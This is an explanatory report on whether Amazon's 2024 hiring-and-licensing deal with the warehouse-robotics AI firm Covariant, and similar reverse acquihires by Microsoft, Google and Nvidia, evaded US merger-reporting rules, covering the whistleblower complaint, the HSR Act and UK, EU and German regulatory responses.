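# Antitrust scrutiny of Amazon's Covariant deal and similar AI talent deals

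## What Amazon took from Covariant and how three earlier deals worked

On 30 August 2024 Amazon announced that it was hiring three founders and about a quarter of the employees of Covariant, a California company that makes AI for warehouse robots. Amazon also licensed Covariant's AI models. It did not buy the company, which kept its name, technology and customers. Three other deals that year had much the same form: Microsoft with Inflection AI in March, Amazon with Adept in June, and Google with Character.AI at the start of August.

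The form of these deals matters because of antitrust law, which protects competition between firms. In a process called merger review, competition authorities examine many large company purchases, often before they close, and can block them or attach conditions. When a firm hires people and licenses software, it is much less clear that it has bought a company, and critics say Amazon, Microsoft and Google chose this form for that reason. A whistleblower has made this charge about Covariant to US regulators. Most of what outsiders know about the contract comes from that complaint, because Amazon and Covariant announced only the outline of the deal and gave no prices.

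Pieter Abbeel, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, started Covariant in 2017 with three of his former students, Peter Chen, Rocky Duan and Tianhao Zhang. Their main product, the Covariant Brain, is software that runs robot arms. According to GeekWire, its uses include picking and sorting orders, feeding items onto sorting lines and unloading pallets. Covariant's customers included the healthcare supplier McKesson, the German retailer Otto Group and Radial, which ships orders for online shops. From 2018, Covariant collected data from robot arms working in warehouses. It used such data, along with text, images and video, to train RFM-1, a foundation model it launched in March 2024. Foundation models are large general models that developers can adapt to many tasks. According to *Amazon Boosted by Covariant*, RFM-1 lets robots follow commands given as text or images.

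Technology firms have long bought small companies mainly for their staff. Such a purchase is called an acquihire, a word that dates from around 2005 according to Competition on the Merits' *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?* The buyer gets everything the startup owns, though it often shelves the product and moves the engineers to other work. In a reverse acquihire, a large firm hires a startup's leaders and staff and licenses its technology, while the startup remains a separate company. Antitrust lawyers often say plain "acquihire" when they mean the reverse kind, according to Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets*. Kazimirov prefers the term "quasi-merger" in *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions* (2025), a working paper for the American Antitrust Institute.

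### The people, the licence and the money

Abbeel, Chen and Duan were Covariant's president, chief executive and chief technology officer. Only Zhang, the fourth founder, stayed. Amazon said the others it hired were research scientists and engineers, and that the whole group made up around a quarter of Covariant's workforce. GeekWire found more than 160 Covariant employees on LinkedIn, so the group probably numbered about 40. They joined the Amazon division that builds robots for its warehouses. In December 2025 Amazon put Abbeel in charge of its frontier model research, according to Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025).

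Covariant owns its software, so engineers who move to Amazon cannot bring it with them without a licence. Amazon's licence covers Covariant's robotic foundation models, which Amazon said it would embed in its existing fleet of robots. The licence is non-exclusive, so Covariant can still use the models and license them to others. An exclusive licence would have reserved the models for Amazon and left Covariant with little to sell.

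The licence also provides a way to pay the startup's investors. In an ordinary acquihire, the buyer pays one price for the company and the parties then argue over how to divide it. In *Acqui-Hiring*, Polsky and Coyle (2013) identified the split between engineers and outside investors as the most important point in these negotiations. They predicted a norm under which investors would at least get their money back. In a reverse acquihire, the hired staff get pay and shares from their new employer, while the licence fee goes to the startup, which can pass it on to its investors. Covariant's investors had put in $222 million, including $75 million in April 2023, when the company's reported valuation was $625 million.

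The company that remained after the hired staff left had new leaders from the first day. Ted Stinson, previously chief operating officer, became chief executive and ran the company with Zhang. Amazon said Covariant would continue to serve its dozens of customers and build on its technology. GeekWire put Covariant's remaining staff at roughly 120 people.

### What the whistleblower alleges

On 18 January 2025, Joseph Menn reported in the Washington Post that a whistleblower had filed a complaint about the deal with the Justice Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares merger enforcement with the Justice Department. According to Newsmax's *Whistleblower* (2025), the complaint mainly alleges that Amazon illegally disguised what was essentially an acquisition, and that the authorities would have stopped it.

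The whistleblower puts the price at $380 million, with another $20 million in licence fees due a year after closing. If those figures are right, Amazon paid a little under two-thirds of Covariant's 2023 valuation and well over the $222 million that investors had put in, which was enough to repay them all. But according to unverified accounts of the deal, the founders received large payouts while investors and ordinary employees got very little. That would be the opposite of the norm that Polsky and Coyle expected. Outsiders cannot check this because there is no public breakdown of the money.

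According to the summary in AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Inside AI #4*, deal documents show restrictions on Covariant's ability to sell licences to others. Covariant would allegedly owe Amazon penalties if it made certain sales or licensing agreements. This is probably the most important allegation in the complaint, because the non-exclusive licence is the feature that most clearly separates the deal from a purchase. A licence can be nominally non-exclusive while another clause makes further licences too expensive to grant. How much the clause mattered would depend on figures that are not public, such as the size of the penalty and the level of sales at which it applied.

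The whistleblower also calls Covariant a "zombie", a company that exists on paper mainly to collect the last $20 million. That is hard to reconcile with Amazon's description of a business with dozens of customers, but the two accounts are five months apart, and a company can decline a lot in that time after losing its research leaders.

Covariant's CEO was allegedly recorded saying that Amazon chose this structure because a direct acquisition "would have had a transaction blocked". The AI Whistleblower Initiative's summary does not name the CEO, and Covariant had two in 2024. Chen held the post until the deal and then went to work for Amazon, and Stinson held it afterwards. How strong the evidence is depends partly on which of them was speaking. Chen, as chief executive during the negotiations, would have been well placed to hear Amazon's reasons directly. Stinson might have been repeating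 what others told him, or explaining to a disappointed audience why nobody had bought the company. Because either man would have been speaking as Amazon's counterparty, the remark would be good evidence of what Covariant's management believed and somewhat weaker evidence of what Amazon intended.

According to Newsmax, Amazon replied that it had bought a non-exclusive licence and left Covariant free to pursue other deals. This contradicts the "zombie" charge fairly directly, but not necessarily the charge about penalties, since a company can be free to pursue other deals and still owe money when it makes them.

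### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

Three earlier deals took the same form as Amazon's deal with Covariant. Most of the table below comes from Kazimirov's detailed account of them. The figure for the Covariant payment comes from the whistleblower.

| Deal | Announced | Staff hired | Reported payment | Licence | Remaining company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | 19 March 2024 | Two of three founders, almost all employees | $620 million or about $650 million | Non-exclusive | New chief executive and team; turned to business customers |
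| Amazon–Adept | 28 June 2024 | Founders and about two-thirds of employees (reports differ) | Undisclosed | Non-exclusive | Kept building AI agents, without new models of its own |
| Google–Character.AI | 2 August 2024 | Both founders and 30 of about 130 employees | About $2.7 billion | Non-exclusive | Kept its chatbot app; moved to open-source models |
| Amazon–Covariant | 30 August 2024 | Three of four founders, about a quarter of employees | $380 million plus $20 million (alleged) | Non-exclusive (alleged limits on other sales) | New chief executive; said to keep serving customers |

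Inflection, founded in 2022, trained its own language models to run a chatbot called Pi. It had raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $4 billion. Microsoft hired the founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan to run a new consumer AI division, and also hired nearly all the other staff. Kazimirov puts the licence fee at $620 million. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three US senators writing to the Justice Department and the FTC, put it at about $650 million, as does BusinessWorld's *FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept*. Kazimirov says investors got back 1.1 to 1.5 times their money from the fee and kept their shares in Inflection. Neither fee would cover the more than $1 billion Inflection had raised, so either some of the money came from elsewhere or Kazimirov's figure leaves out some investors.

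Inflection also shows how a non-exclusive licence can lose its value without any restrictive clause. The company kept its intellectual property and could license it to anyone but, as Kazimirov points out, it no longer employed the people who could develop the models further. A language model that nobody improves soon falls behind its competitors, so other firms have less and less reason to pay for it. If that is right, the licence terms alone are a poor guide to whether the company left behind can compete, and this applies to Covariant even if the allegation about penalties is false.

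Adept set out to build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in other software on a user's behalf. It raised over $400 million and reached a valuation of about $1 billion, but never had a commercially successful product. Reports disagree about how many of its people went to Amazon:

- Sherwood News' *Amazon acquires AI startup one employee at a time* relays a figure of close to 66% from The Verge, and Kazimirov also gives two-thirds.
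- Reynolds Center's *Tuesday's 2-Minute Tip* has Amazon hiring the majority of a team of 100.
- GeekWire, in its article on Covariant, says about a third.
- The announcement, as NBC Philadelphia quotes it, mentions only the chief executive David Luan and "a few other deeply talented team members".

Two-thirds looks like the best estimate. GeekWire's figure may be the share that stayed, though that is a guess. The payment is even less clear. BusinessWorld wrote in July 2024 that it was unclear whether Adept's investors had received anything. Kazimirov, drawing on later reporting, says that most of the licence fee was to go to the investors and a small part was to fund the remaining team.

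Google's deal with Character.AI differed from the others on price. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google to start the company in 2021, after Google declined to release a chatbot they had built there. Character.AI raised $193 million and had a valuation of $1 billion in 2023. Google's deal paid investors about $88 a share, roughly 2.5 times the 2023 price. That implies a value of around $2.5 billion, near the $2.7 billion that most press reports give for the whole deal. Inflection's fee was about a sixth of its last valuation, and Covariant's alleged price was less than two-thirds of its own. Kazimirov treats a premium paid to investors as one clue that a buyer wanted to remove a future competitor. The complaint's figures show no such premium for Covariant. They seem more consistent with a company whose prospects had worsened since 2023, or with a deal that excluded part of the business.

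Covariant lost about a quarter of its staff, a much smaller share than Inflection or Adept did. This appears to help Amazon, since a company that keeps three-quarters of its people has not obviously been absorbed. But Character.AI also lost only about a quarter of its staff, and it still gave up training its own models, which it had set out to do in competition with OpenAI. The parties attributed the change to the enormous cost of developing cutting-edge models, so the departures may not have caused it. Still, the people who left included the founders and 30 members of the research team, and the group that left Covariant had a similar make-up. The headcount is decent evidence that Covariant could keep its robots running for existing customers, but not much evidence of whether it could build a successor to RFM-1.

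### Why Amazon might have expected trouble with a purchase

Amazon seems to have considered buying Covariant. According to GeekWire, Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that Covariant had received "takeover interest" from Amazon. By then, an Amazon robotics purchase had recently failed.

In 2022 Amazon agreed to buy iRobot, which makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, for $1.7 billion. The Blaze, relaying a report by Politico, wrote that the FTC might move to stop the deal, and the European Union's competition authority also had objections. Amazon gave up in January 2024, seven months before the Covariant announcement. No authority had formally prohibited the purchase, but after well over a year of waiting, approval looked out of reach. A startup that lives on investors' money may not survive a wait that long, even if regulators eventually approve the deal. So a Covariant executive could have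 called a purchase "blocked" without expecting a formal ban.

The iRobot deal is only a partial precedent. iRobot sold a consumer product, partly through Amazon's own store, and a central worry in Europe was that Amazon would disadvantage competing vacuum cleaners there. Covariant sold software to warehouse operators, so a regulator would have needed a different argument. A plausible one is that if Amazon had owned Covariant, it could have raised prices for customers such as Otto Group, which competes with Amazon in online retail, and Radial, which ships goods for other online sellers, or stopped supplying them. A truly non-exclusive licence avoids this problem because Covariant stays free to serve any customer, but the alleged penalties on further sales would bring part of it back.

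Amazon may also have had more ordinary reasons for not buying Covariant outright. According to Kazimirov, a conventional acquisition involves board approvals, extensive disclosure, and long negotiations over who bears the legal risks. Amazon would also have taken on about 120 more employees and a business selling automation to other companies' warehouses, when its stated aim was to improve its own warehouses.

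## Whether US law required the deals to be reported

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR Act) of 1976 usually requires a company making a large acquisition in the United States to report it to the FTC and the Justice Department before the deal closes. Before the act, the authorities had the power to undo harmful mergers but no practical way to stop them in advance, according to Fridman's *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, a 2026 comment in the University of Chicago Law Review.

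A deal has to be reported if it passes four tests:

1. The buyer acquires something that counts. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry*, that means voting securities, assets, or an interest that gives control of a non-corporate entity such as a partnership.
2. The acquisition is worth more than a threshold that the FTC adjusts every year. It was $119.5 million in 2024 and is $133.9 million in 2026.
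3. The parties are large enough. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026) puts the requirement at $267.8 million in assets or annual sales for one side and $26.8 million for the other. Deals worth more than $535.5 million need not pass this test.
4. No exemption applies. Exemptions cover some real estate, for example, and some shares that investors hold passively.

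After filing, the parties must wait 30 days, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Announces Revised Thresholds for HSR Filings and Interlocking Directorates*. During that time the authorities can let the deal go ahead or make a "second request", a demand for more documents and information that prolongs the wait. A buyer that doesn't have to file can close as soon as the contract allows.

### Covariant under the four tests

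The $380 million the whistleblower alleged Amazon paid for the Covariant deal is about 3.2 times the 2024 reporting threshold, even without the further $20 million. The size of the parties also mattered. The HSR figures all rise by the same proportion, so the 2024 party-size figures were roughly $239 million and $24 million, and they applied to deals worth up to about $478 million. Amazon is far above the higher figure. Covariant's balance sheet is not public, but it had raised $75 million sixteen months earlier, so it probably had assets of at least $24 million. No exemption obviously applies.

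Whether Amazon had to report the deal therefore depends on whether it acquired anything that counts under the reporting rules. If it acquired assets worth even a third of the alleged price, it almost certainly had to file. It did not have to file if it only hired people and took a non-exclusive licence, and that would be true even at ten times the price.

According to the law firm HSF Kramer's article *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), the FTC office that handles HSR filings has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset, whatever its price. This is presumably because the owner gives nothing up. Hiring does not count as acquiring an asset either, even when the people are essential to the business, because an employer does not own its staff.

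An exclusive licence is closer to a sale, because the owner gives up the right to deal with anyone else. Under an FTC rule for the drug industry, a transfer of patent rights can be an asset acquisition even if the seller keeps a limited right to manufacture for the buyer. A federal appeals court upheld this rule in 2015. Fridman concludes from the case that a transfer need not be exclusive to count as an acquisition, but this seems to go too far. A drug company that may manufacture only for its licensee cannot sell the drug to anyone else, whereas Covariant, at least on paper, could keep selling to any customer.

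For other industries, the FTC and the Justice Department issued joint licensing guidelines in 2017. Under these, the agencies analyse exclusive licences as they would mergers, including licences that are nominally non-exclusive but "exclusive in fact". The guidelines explain how to judge a deal's effects on competition and do not create a duty to file. But even HSF Kramer, which is sceptical that reverse acquihires are reportable, accepts that the label on a licence does not settle the matter, and gives the example of a startup that grants a non-exclusive licence and then dissolves.

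### Whether Covariant's licence was exclusive in substance

The whistleblower alleges that Covariant would owe Amazon penalties for certain sales or licences. If another warehouse operator offered Covariant $5 million for a licence that would trigger a $20 million penalty, Covariant would have the right to grant it but would lose $15 million by doing so. If the penalty exceeded every realistic offer, Amazon's licence would be exclusive in substance. If the penalties were small, or applied only to a few of Amazon's direct competitors, the licence would still be non-exclusive in the ordinary sense.

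Even heavy penalties on new licences might not make Amazon's licence effectively exclusive. According to Amazon, Covariant went on using its own models to serve its customers, and an owner that does this keeps much of what it would normally give up under an exclusive licence. So it matters whether the alleged penalties on "sales" also stopped Covariant from taking on new customers.

The best evidence would be the licence agreement and any side agreements, which would show what triggers a penalty and how large it is. Covariant's sales records since August 2024 would show whether it signed anyone new, and its correspondence with companies it turned away might show why. Amazon's internal valuation of the deal would also help. If Amazon's staff had valued keeping the models from competitors at more than $119.5 million, the licence would be hard to describe as simple permission to use software.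 The authorities may already have some of this evidence, since the whistleblower's account draws on deal documents.

### The avoidance rule

The HSR rules also include an avoidance rule, 16 CFR 801.90, under which the authorities disregard any transaction or device that the parties used "for the purpose of avoiding" the duty to file. They instead apply the Act to the substance of the deal. The government therefore has to show both that the parties used a device to avoid filing and that the underlying deal was reportable.

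In a 2019 blog post, after settling a case against Canon and Toshiba, FTC staff explained how they judge whether a deal was structured to avoid the filing requirement. Toshiba was in financial trouble and needed the proceeds from selling its medical subsidiary before its financial year ended in March 2016, which left no time for merger review. Canon paid about $6 billion for options and a single non-voting share, while a company set up for the purpose paid $900 for all the voting shares. Canon took control that December, after the authorities had cleared the deal. The staff accepted that Toshiba's wish for quick money might have been legitimate, but they considered the structure an avoidance device because that benefit came directly from delaying the filing. They would not have drawn the same conclusion from a tax saving unrelated to the filing.

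This test is awkward for technology companies because a common defence of reverse acquihires is their speed. At a May 2026 panel summarised by Cornerstone Research, Laura-Lucia Richter of Google called speed the main business reason for them. Companies save some of this time by skipping a long examination of the startup's contracts and liabilities, which is unrelated to the HSR Act. They save the rest by skipping merger review, the kind of benefit the FTC staff had in mind. Competition on the Merits argues that most of these companies would have chosen the same structure even if filing had not been an issue. Yet the article also gives early closing as the main business benefit, and the deals close early partly because the companies do not file.

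The FTC's top antitrust official has gone much further, saying that reverse acquihires appear designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). "Solely" is probably too strong for Covariant, since Amazon may also have had ordinary business reasons for not buying the company.

Proving that a deal was meant to avoid review would not be enough. In an example from FTC staff, an investor who deliberately buys just under the threshold to escape review breaks no rule, because the purchase is in substance what it appears to be. Likewise, choosing a lawful form that needs no filing is a "device" only if it conceals something reportable. HSF Kramer listed warning signs from past cases, such as an intermediary buying on someone else's behalf or ownership that shifts after clearance, and found none of them in a typical reverse acquihire.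 This offers Amazon only limited reassurance, since those cases were about share purchases and a deal built around hiring would naturally look different. Still, the government would have no precedent for applying the rule to this kind of deal.

### What the CEO's remark would prove

A recent settlement concerned a comparable deal by the medical device maker Edwards Lifesciences, which in 2024 wanted to buy JC Medical, a company testing a heart valve. The owner, Genesis MedTech, valued JC Medical at $125 million to $150 million. According to the FTC's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Edwards paid $115 million plus future payments worth about $1.8 million, which kept the price just below the $119.5 million reporting threshold. Eighteen days later it invested $25 million in Genesis. The government alleged that part of this investment was really payment for JC Medical, and that this part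 pushed the price over the threshold. According to the law firm Proskauer, Edwards had described the acquisition in a message as "below the threshold! Intentional".

The remark about a blocked transaction that Covariant's CEO allegedly made is much weaker evidence than the Edwards message, which came from the buyer and was specifically about the filing threshold. The Covariant remark does not mention filing or even the United States, and European objections had been a large part of Amazon's trouble with iRobot. It could mean that Amazon wanted to escape review, or that Amazon expected objections to owning Covariant and chose a deal it thought would do less harm to competition, which would be a legitimate reason. The remark is a good reason to ask for Amazon's own documents, but it probably would not prove purpose by itself. The Edwards case was also different because nobody doubted that Edwards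 had bought a company, and the dispute was only about the price.

### Penalties for failing to file

The maximum penalty is $53,088 a day, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The Perils of Ignoring the HSR Act* (2026). If Amazon was required to file, and the deal closed on the day it was announced, the maximum penalty would have reached about $44 million by early December 2026, roughly 12% of the alleged price.

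Actual penalties are usually much lower than the maximum. Edwards and Genesis could have faced more than $38 million in total penalties, according to Davis Polk's *FTC secures record-breaking fines for failure to file HSR*, but they settled for $12 million and denied wrongdoing. The FTC called this the largest penalty ever for failing to file. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), the FTC generally does not seek penalties when a company reports its own first, inadvertent failure to file, but routinely does so where it suspects bad faith. Amazon could argue that it relied on the filing office's long-standing position on non-exclusive licences. That argument would be much weaker if its lawyers knew the licence was exclusive in practice.

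### Section 7 and unreported deals

Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions likely to substantially lessen competition, whether or not they had to be reported, and the authorities can sue after a deal has closed. FTC commissioner Mark Meador made this point about talent deals in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026).

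But Section 7 also requires an acquisition. Ryan Quillian, a former FTC lawyer, told the panel covered by Cornerstone Research that Section 7 would be difficult to apply to deals in which no shares or assets change hands and the licence is not exclusive. Some courts have read the law broadly. In 1960 a federal court in New York called "acquire" and "assets" "generic, imprecise terms", and a later appeals court treated patents as assets. So a licence that the FTC's filing office would ignore might still count as an acquisition under Section 7, though no court has decided this for a reverse acquihire. Even then, the government would have to prove likely harm to competition.

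### Whether there is a loophole to close

Fridman argues that the authorities could bring reverse acquihires under the HSR Act without new legislation, by treating a startup's know-how and business information as assets. They already treat these as assets when they order merging companies to sell part of their business to preserve competition. One such order defined business information to include the "unwritten knowledge of employees". Fridman reasons that if one company can sell this knowledge, another can acquire it. In 1990, FTC staff also agreed that the Act covered a purchase consisting only of intangible assets, including know-how and goodwill.

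The size of the payments is Fridman's other main evidence. As of 2018, the highest upfront fee for a major drug licence was $240 million, and licences for AI training data have typically cost between $500,000 and $50 million a year. These are loose comparisons for robot software, but $380 million still suggests that Amazon was paying for more than permission to use some models. A rule aimed only at licences would be easy to get around, because the parties could relabel the money. About $30 million of Microsoft's payment to Inflection was already for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Fridman therefore proposes looking at the total payment, the number and importance of the people who move, and whether the buyer takes over the startup's old business. These criteria fit Inflection well but Covariant less well, since most of Covariant's staff stayed and it said it would keep serving its customers.

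A good objection is that the know-how in those orders usually comes with a business that uses it, and Fridman acknowledges that no order has treated employees themselves as assets. Quillian pointed out that under Section 6 of the Clayton Act, labour is not a commodity. Fridman replies that hiring alone should not count, and that these deals differ from ordinary recruitment because they include a large payment to the startup. This is reasonable, but companies would have to guess how large a payment would make a deal reportable. The FTC might also struggle to defend a broader definition in court, because the 2015 ruling on drug patents relied on a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024.

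The authorities do not seem to have a settled view. *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that a senior FTC staff member said on 19 March 2026 that the deals clearly amount to acquiring assets. Six days later, in the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), the authorities asked whether the current rules "adequately capture" such deals and said they were considering changes, which suggests that the existing rules do not clearly apply. Amazon probably had no duty to report the Covariant deal under the filing office's established position, unless the alleged penalties made the licence exclusive.

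Competition on the Merits argues that the reporting question matters little because the authorities can investigate and sue without a filing. If they act quickly, they can ask a court for an emergency order before a deal closes. Undoing a reverse acquihire should also be easier than undoing a merger, since there are no physical assets to separate. But Amazon cannot simply hand back researchers who would rather stay, and the article concedes that courts in practice want evidence of actual harm once a deal has closed. That evidence might never exist for a startup whose best products may have been years away.

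The authorities can also miss details of deals that nobody reports to them. The FTC discovered the link between Edwards' two payments only while suing to block another Edwards purchase, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. Amazon announced its deal with Covariant, but the alleged penalties became public only because of a whistleblower.

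## What regulators and lawmakers have done

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have blocked, undone or penalised a reverse acquihire. The UK and German competition authorities have each published a conclusion on whether one such deal, between Microsoft and Inflection, was a merger. US authorities have looked into several deals without announcing a result for any of them, and most news of their work comes from anonymous sources. Their steps have ranged from informal inquiries, in which a company can choose how much to answer, to formal investigations, in which officials can compel it to hand over documents.

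| Deal | Authority | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | FTC | Investigation, in the news from June 2024 | None public |
| Microsoft–Inflection | CMA | Merger inquiry, July to September 2024 | A merger, but cleared |
| Microsoft–Inflection | European Commission | Requests for review from seven member states | No decision |
| Microsoft–Inflection | German cartel office | Examination, autumn 2024 | A merger, but too little business in Germany |
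| Amazon–Adept | FTC | Informal inquiry, July 2024 | None public |
| Google–Character.AI | Justice Department | Investigation, in the news from May 2025 | None public |
| Amazon–Covariant | FTC | Review of the whistleblower's complaint, January 2025 | None public |
| Nvidia–Groq | Justice Department | Investigation, in the news from September 2026 | None public |

### Why the CMA called the Inflection deal a merger and cleared it

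The Wall Street Journal reported on 6 June 2024 that the FTC was investigating Microsoft's deal with Inflection. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says*, the agency wanted to know whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid merger disclosure requirements. Nothing further about that investigation is public.

The CMA was quicker and more open. It launched a merger inquiry into Microsoft's deal with Inflection on 16 July 2024 and cleared it on 4 September (*Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024). It later published its reasoning in a long decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024).

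UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities, regardless of which legal company carries them out, so the law could apply even though Inflection still existed. The CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had acquired a working business or only "bare assets", meaning things it could have obtained separately by hiring staff and buying equipment on the open market.

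Microsoft argued that it had only bare assets:

- Inflection's employees had each resigned and accepted an individual offer, and the deal did not depend on a minimum number of them accepting.
- The licence was there so that they could use what they knew without being sued.
- They now worked on Copilot, Microsoft's own AI assistant.
- Inflection still owned its products and technology and was free to license them to anyone.

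The CMA disagreed. It reasoned that models and chatbots quickly become obsolete without further development, so the team that develops them is the core of the business. Microsoft had hired almost the whole team, and the CMA considered those employees enough on their own to count as an enterprise. The licence strengthened the conclusion because it let the team continue Inflection's plans for consumer products inside Microsoft. Microsoft had also agreed to lend some of the people it hired back to Inflection to help its new staff, which seems like good evidence that the know-how had moved. The CMA also relied on Microsoft's board papers and on what Mustafa Suleyman told Inflection's employees, but it removed most of those passages from the published decision, so outsiders cannot judge how well this evidence supports the decision.

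The deal also had to pass a size test to fall within the CMA's powers. The CMA found that Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of UK visits to chatbot websites, with Inflection adding at most five percentage points. It counted visits to ChatGPT as Microsoft's, reasoning that Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI gave it influence over OpenAI's policy. Without those visits, the deal might well have failed the test.

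The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. Its chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of UK visits and, unlike many competing chatbots, had not grown or kept its audience. Pi's distinguishing feature was emotional intelligence, which competitors did not see as a threat and could have copied if users came to value it. Inflection's plan to sell models to businesses was at an early stage, and none of the potential customers identified anything that made its models more attractive than those of established suppliers. The CMA concluded that there was no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition, so it did not open an in-depth investigation.

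Covariant would be a harder case under this reasoning because most of its staff stayed. But part of a business can be an enterprise under UK law, and the people who build the models might qualify. Microsoft's best argument was that Inflection kept full control of its technology. Amazon could not make that argument as easily if the whistleblower is right that Covariant owes penalties for some sales and licences.

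### Why the European Commission and Germany did not act

The European Commission, which reviews large mergers in the European Union, could not review the Inflection deal on its own initiative because the deal was below the EU's size thresholds. Seven member states asked it to review the deal under Article 22 of the EU merger rules, which lets countries refer smaller deals to it. On 3 September 2024, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of the cancer-test developer Grail, the EU's highest court ruled that a country cannot refer a deal it has no power to review itself. All seven withdrew their requests, according to the European Commission (2024), which had until 19 September to decide on them.

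The Dutch authority, ACM, said that the Inflection deal did not meet the Dutch thresholds and that it had no power to examine deals below them. When the Commission closed its file on the deal, it still regarded the agreements as "a structural change in the market" that amounted to a merger under EU law, Foo reported for Reuters. But this was only a statement in a case that the Commission was dropping, and no court has tested it.

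Germany's cartel office, the Bundeskartellamt, then had to decide whether to act alone. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Microsoft Inflection direct hiring as a new challenge for merger control* (2025), the office had not previously thought that merger law covered direct hiring. It changed its position in a 29 November statement, *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024). After examining Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and its shareholders, the office concluded that taking over the workforce, together with the terms for using Inflection's key intellectual property, amounted to a "de facto takeover".

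German law covers purchases of companies with little revenue if the buyer pays more than €400 million and the target has substantial operations in Germany. Microsoft paid enough in its Inflection deal, but Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users, so the cartel office ended its examination without considering whether the deal harmed competition.

The alleged price for Covariant, $380 million to $400 million, was about €345 million to €360 million at the August 2024 exchange rate, so Amazon's deal would have been too small to meet the German test. LexBlog reported that the cartel office's president, Andreas Mundt, had suggested lowering the threshold to €300 million and counting a company's possible future activities in Germany. The alleged price would have exceeded that lower threshold, and Covariant's work for the German retailer Otto Group might have met the requirement for a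 connection to Germany.

Since the Illumina ruling, some countries have responded by using national powers to "call in" small deals and then refer them to the Commission. Nvidia is challenging such a referral by Italy over its purchase of the software company Run:ai, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). The EU's courts heard the case in March 2026, and Goodwin expected a judgment later in the year. If Nvidia loses, countries with call-in powers could refer future deals like Microsoft's with Inflection to the Commission, though the Netherlands could not have done so in 2024.

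### US questions about Adept, Character.AI and Covariant

On 11 July 2024, thirteen days after the Adept announcement, Senators Ron Wyden, Elizabeth Warren and Peter Welch asked the FTC to investigate Amazon's deal on the same basis as Microsoft's. They wrote in a letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2024) that the deal's structure had let Amazon avoid filing. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which competed with Adept to build general-purpose models.

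Five days later Reuters reported, citing one anonymous source, that the FTC had asked Amazon for more details about its Adept deal. This was an informal inquiry, the lightest step in the table, and Reuters cautioned that such inquiries do not necessarily lead to an official investigation. The July letter may have prompted the inquiry, as Warren and two colleagues wrote in 2026, but the FTC was already investigating the Inflection deal, and Adept was an obvious deal to ask about next.

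Bloomberg reported on 22 May 2025 that the Justice Department was investigating Google's deal with Character.AI. According to Senator Warren's office (2026), the department was examining whether Google had broken antitrust law and whether the companies had structured the deal to avoid scrutiny. In a letter published by her office, senators described the investigation as still under way in February 2026.

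The FTC, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received the whistleblower's complaint about Covariant, but only the FTC is known to have looked at it. Fabbri wrote in *Whistleblower Alleges Amazon's AI Licensing Deal Violated Antitrust Laws*, a summary of the Washington Post's report, that the FTC was reviewing the complaint and that Amazon defended the deal's structure as legal. Reviewing a complaint is a smaller step than opening an investigation and does not mean that officials found the allegations credible. The Justice Department has not publicly said what it did with the complaint, and neither has the SEC, which polices what companies tell investors and has no part in merger review. No later outcome is public from any of the three agencies.

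### Larger deals in 2025

Big technology firms went on making these deals in 2025, usually at much higher prices:

- In June, Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new research lab.
- In July, Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Windsurf, which made an AI coding assistant, and hired two co-founders and members of the research team. Another startup, Cognition AI, bought what remained of Windsurf that same month.
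- In December, Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and hired its founder Jonathan Ross, its president and other staff. The senators put the price at $20 billion, but Reuters later gave $17 billion.

The Scale AI deal differs from the others because Meta bought part of the company, so the need to file depended partly on whether Meta's shares carried voting rights. The Windsurf and Groq deals raise the same question as the Covariant deal. According to a press release from Senator Warren's office (2026), Nvidia had already made a similar deal with Enfabrica, whose technology connects AI chips, in September 2025.

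FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in a television interview on 16 January 2026 that the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires" to make sure they were not a way around merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). Singh reports in *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* that Ferguson blamed the Biden administration's aggressive enforcement for pushing companies towards the practice.

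Ferguson's argument is plausible for the deals of 2024, since Amazon had good reason to avoid another long review after its iRobot purchase failed. But Ferguson has chaired the FTC since January 2025, and all three of the deals above came after that. Goodwin describes the first half of 2026 as a more permissive time for technology mergers, when the authorities allowed several large purchases. If fear of hostile regulators were the main cause, these deals should have become less common by late 2025. Companies probably also like the structure because it is fast, which is an advantage under any administration.

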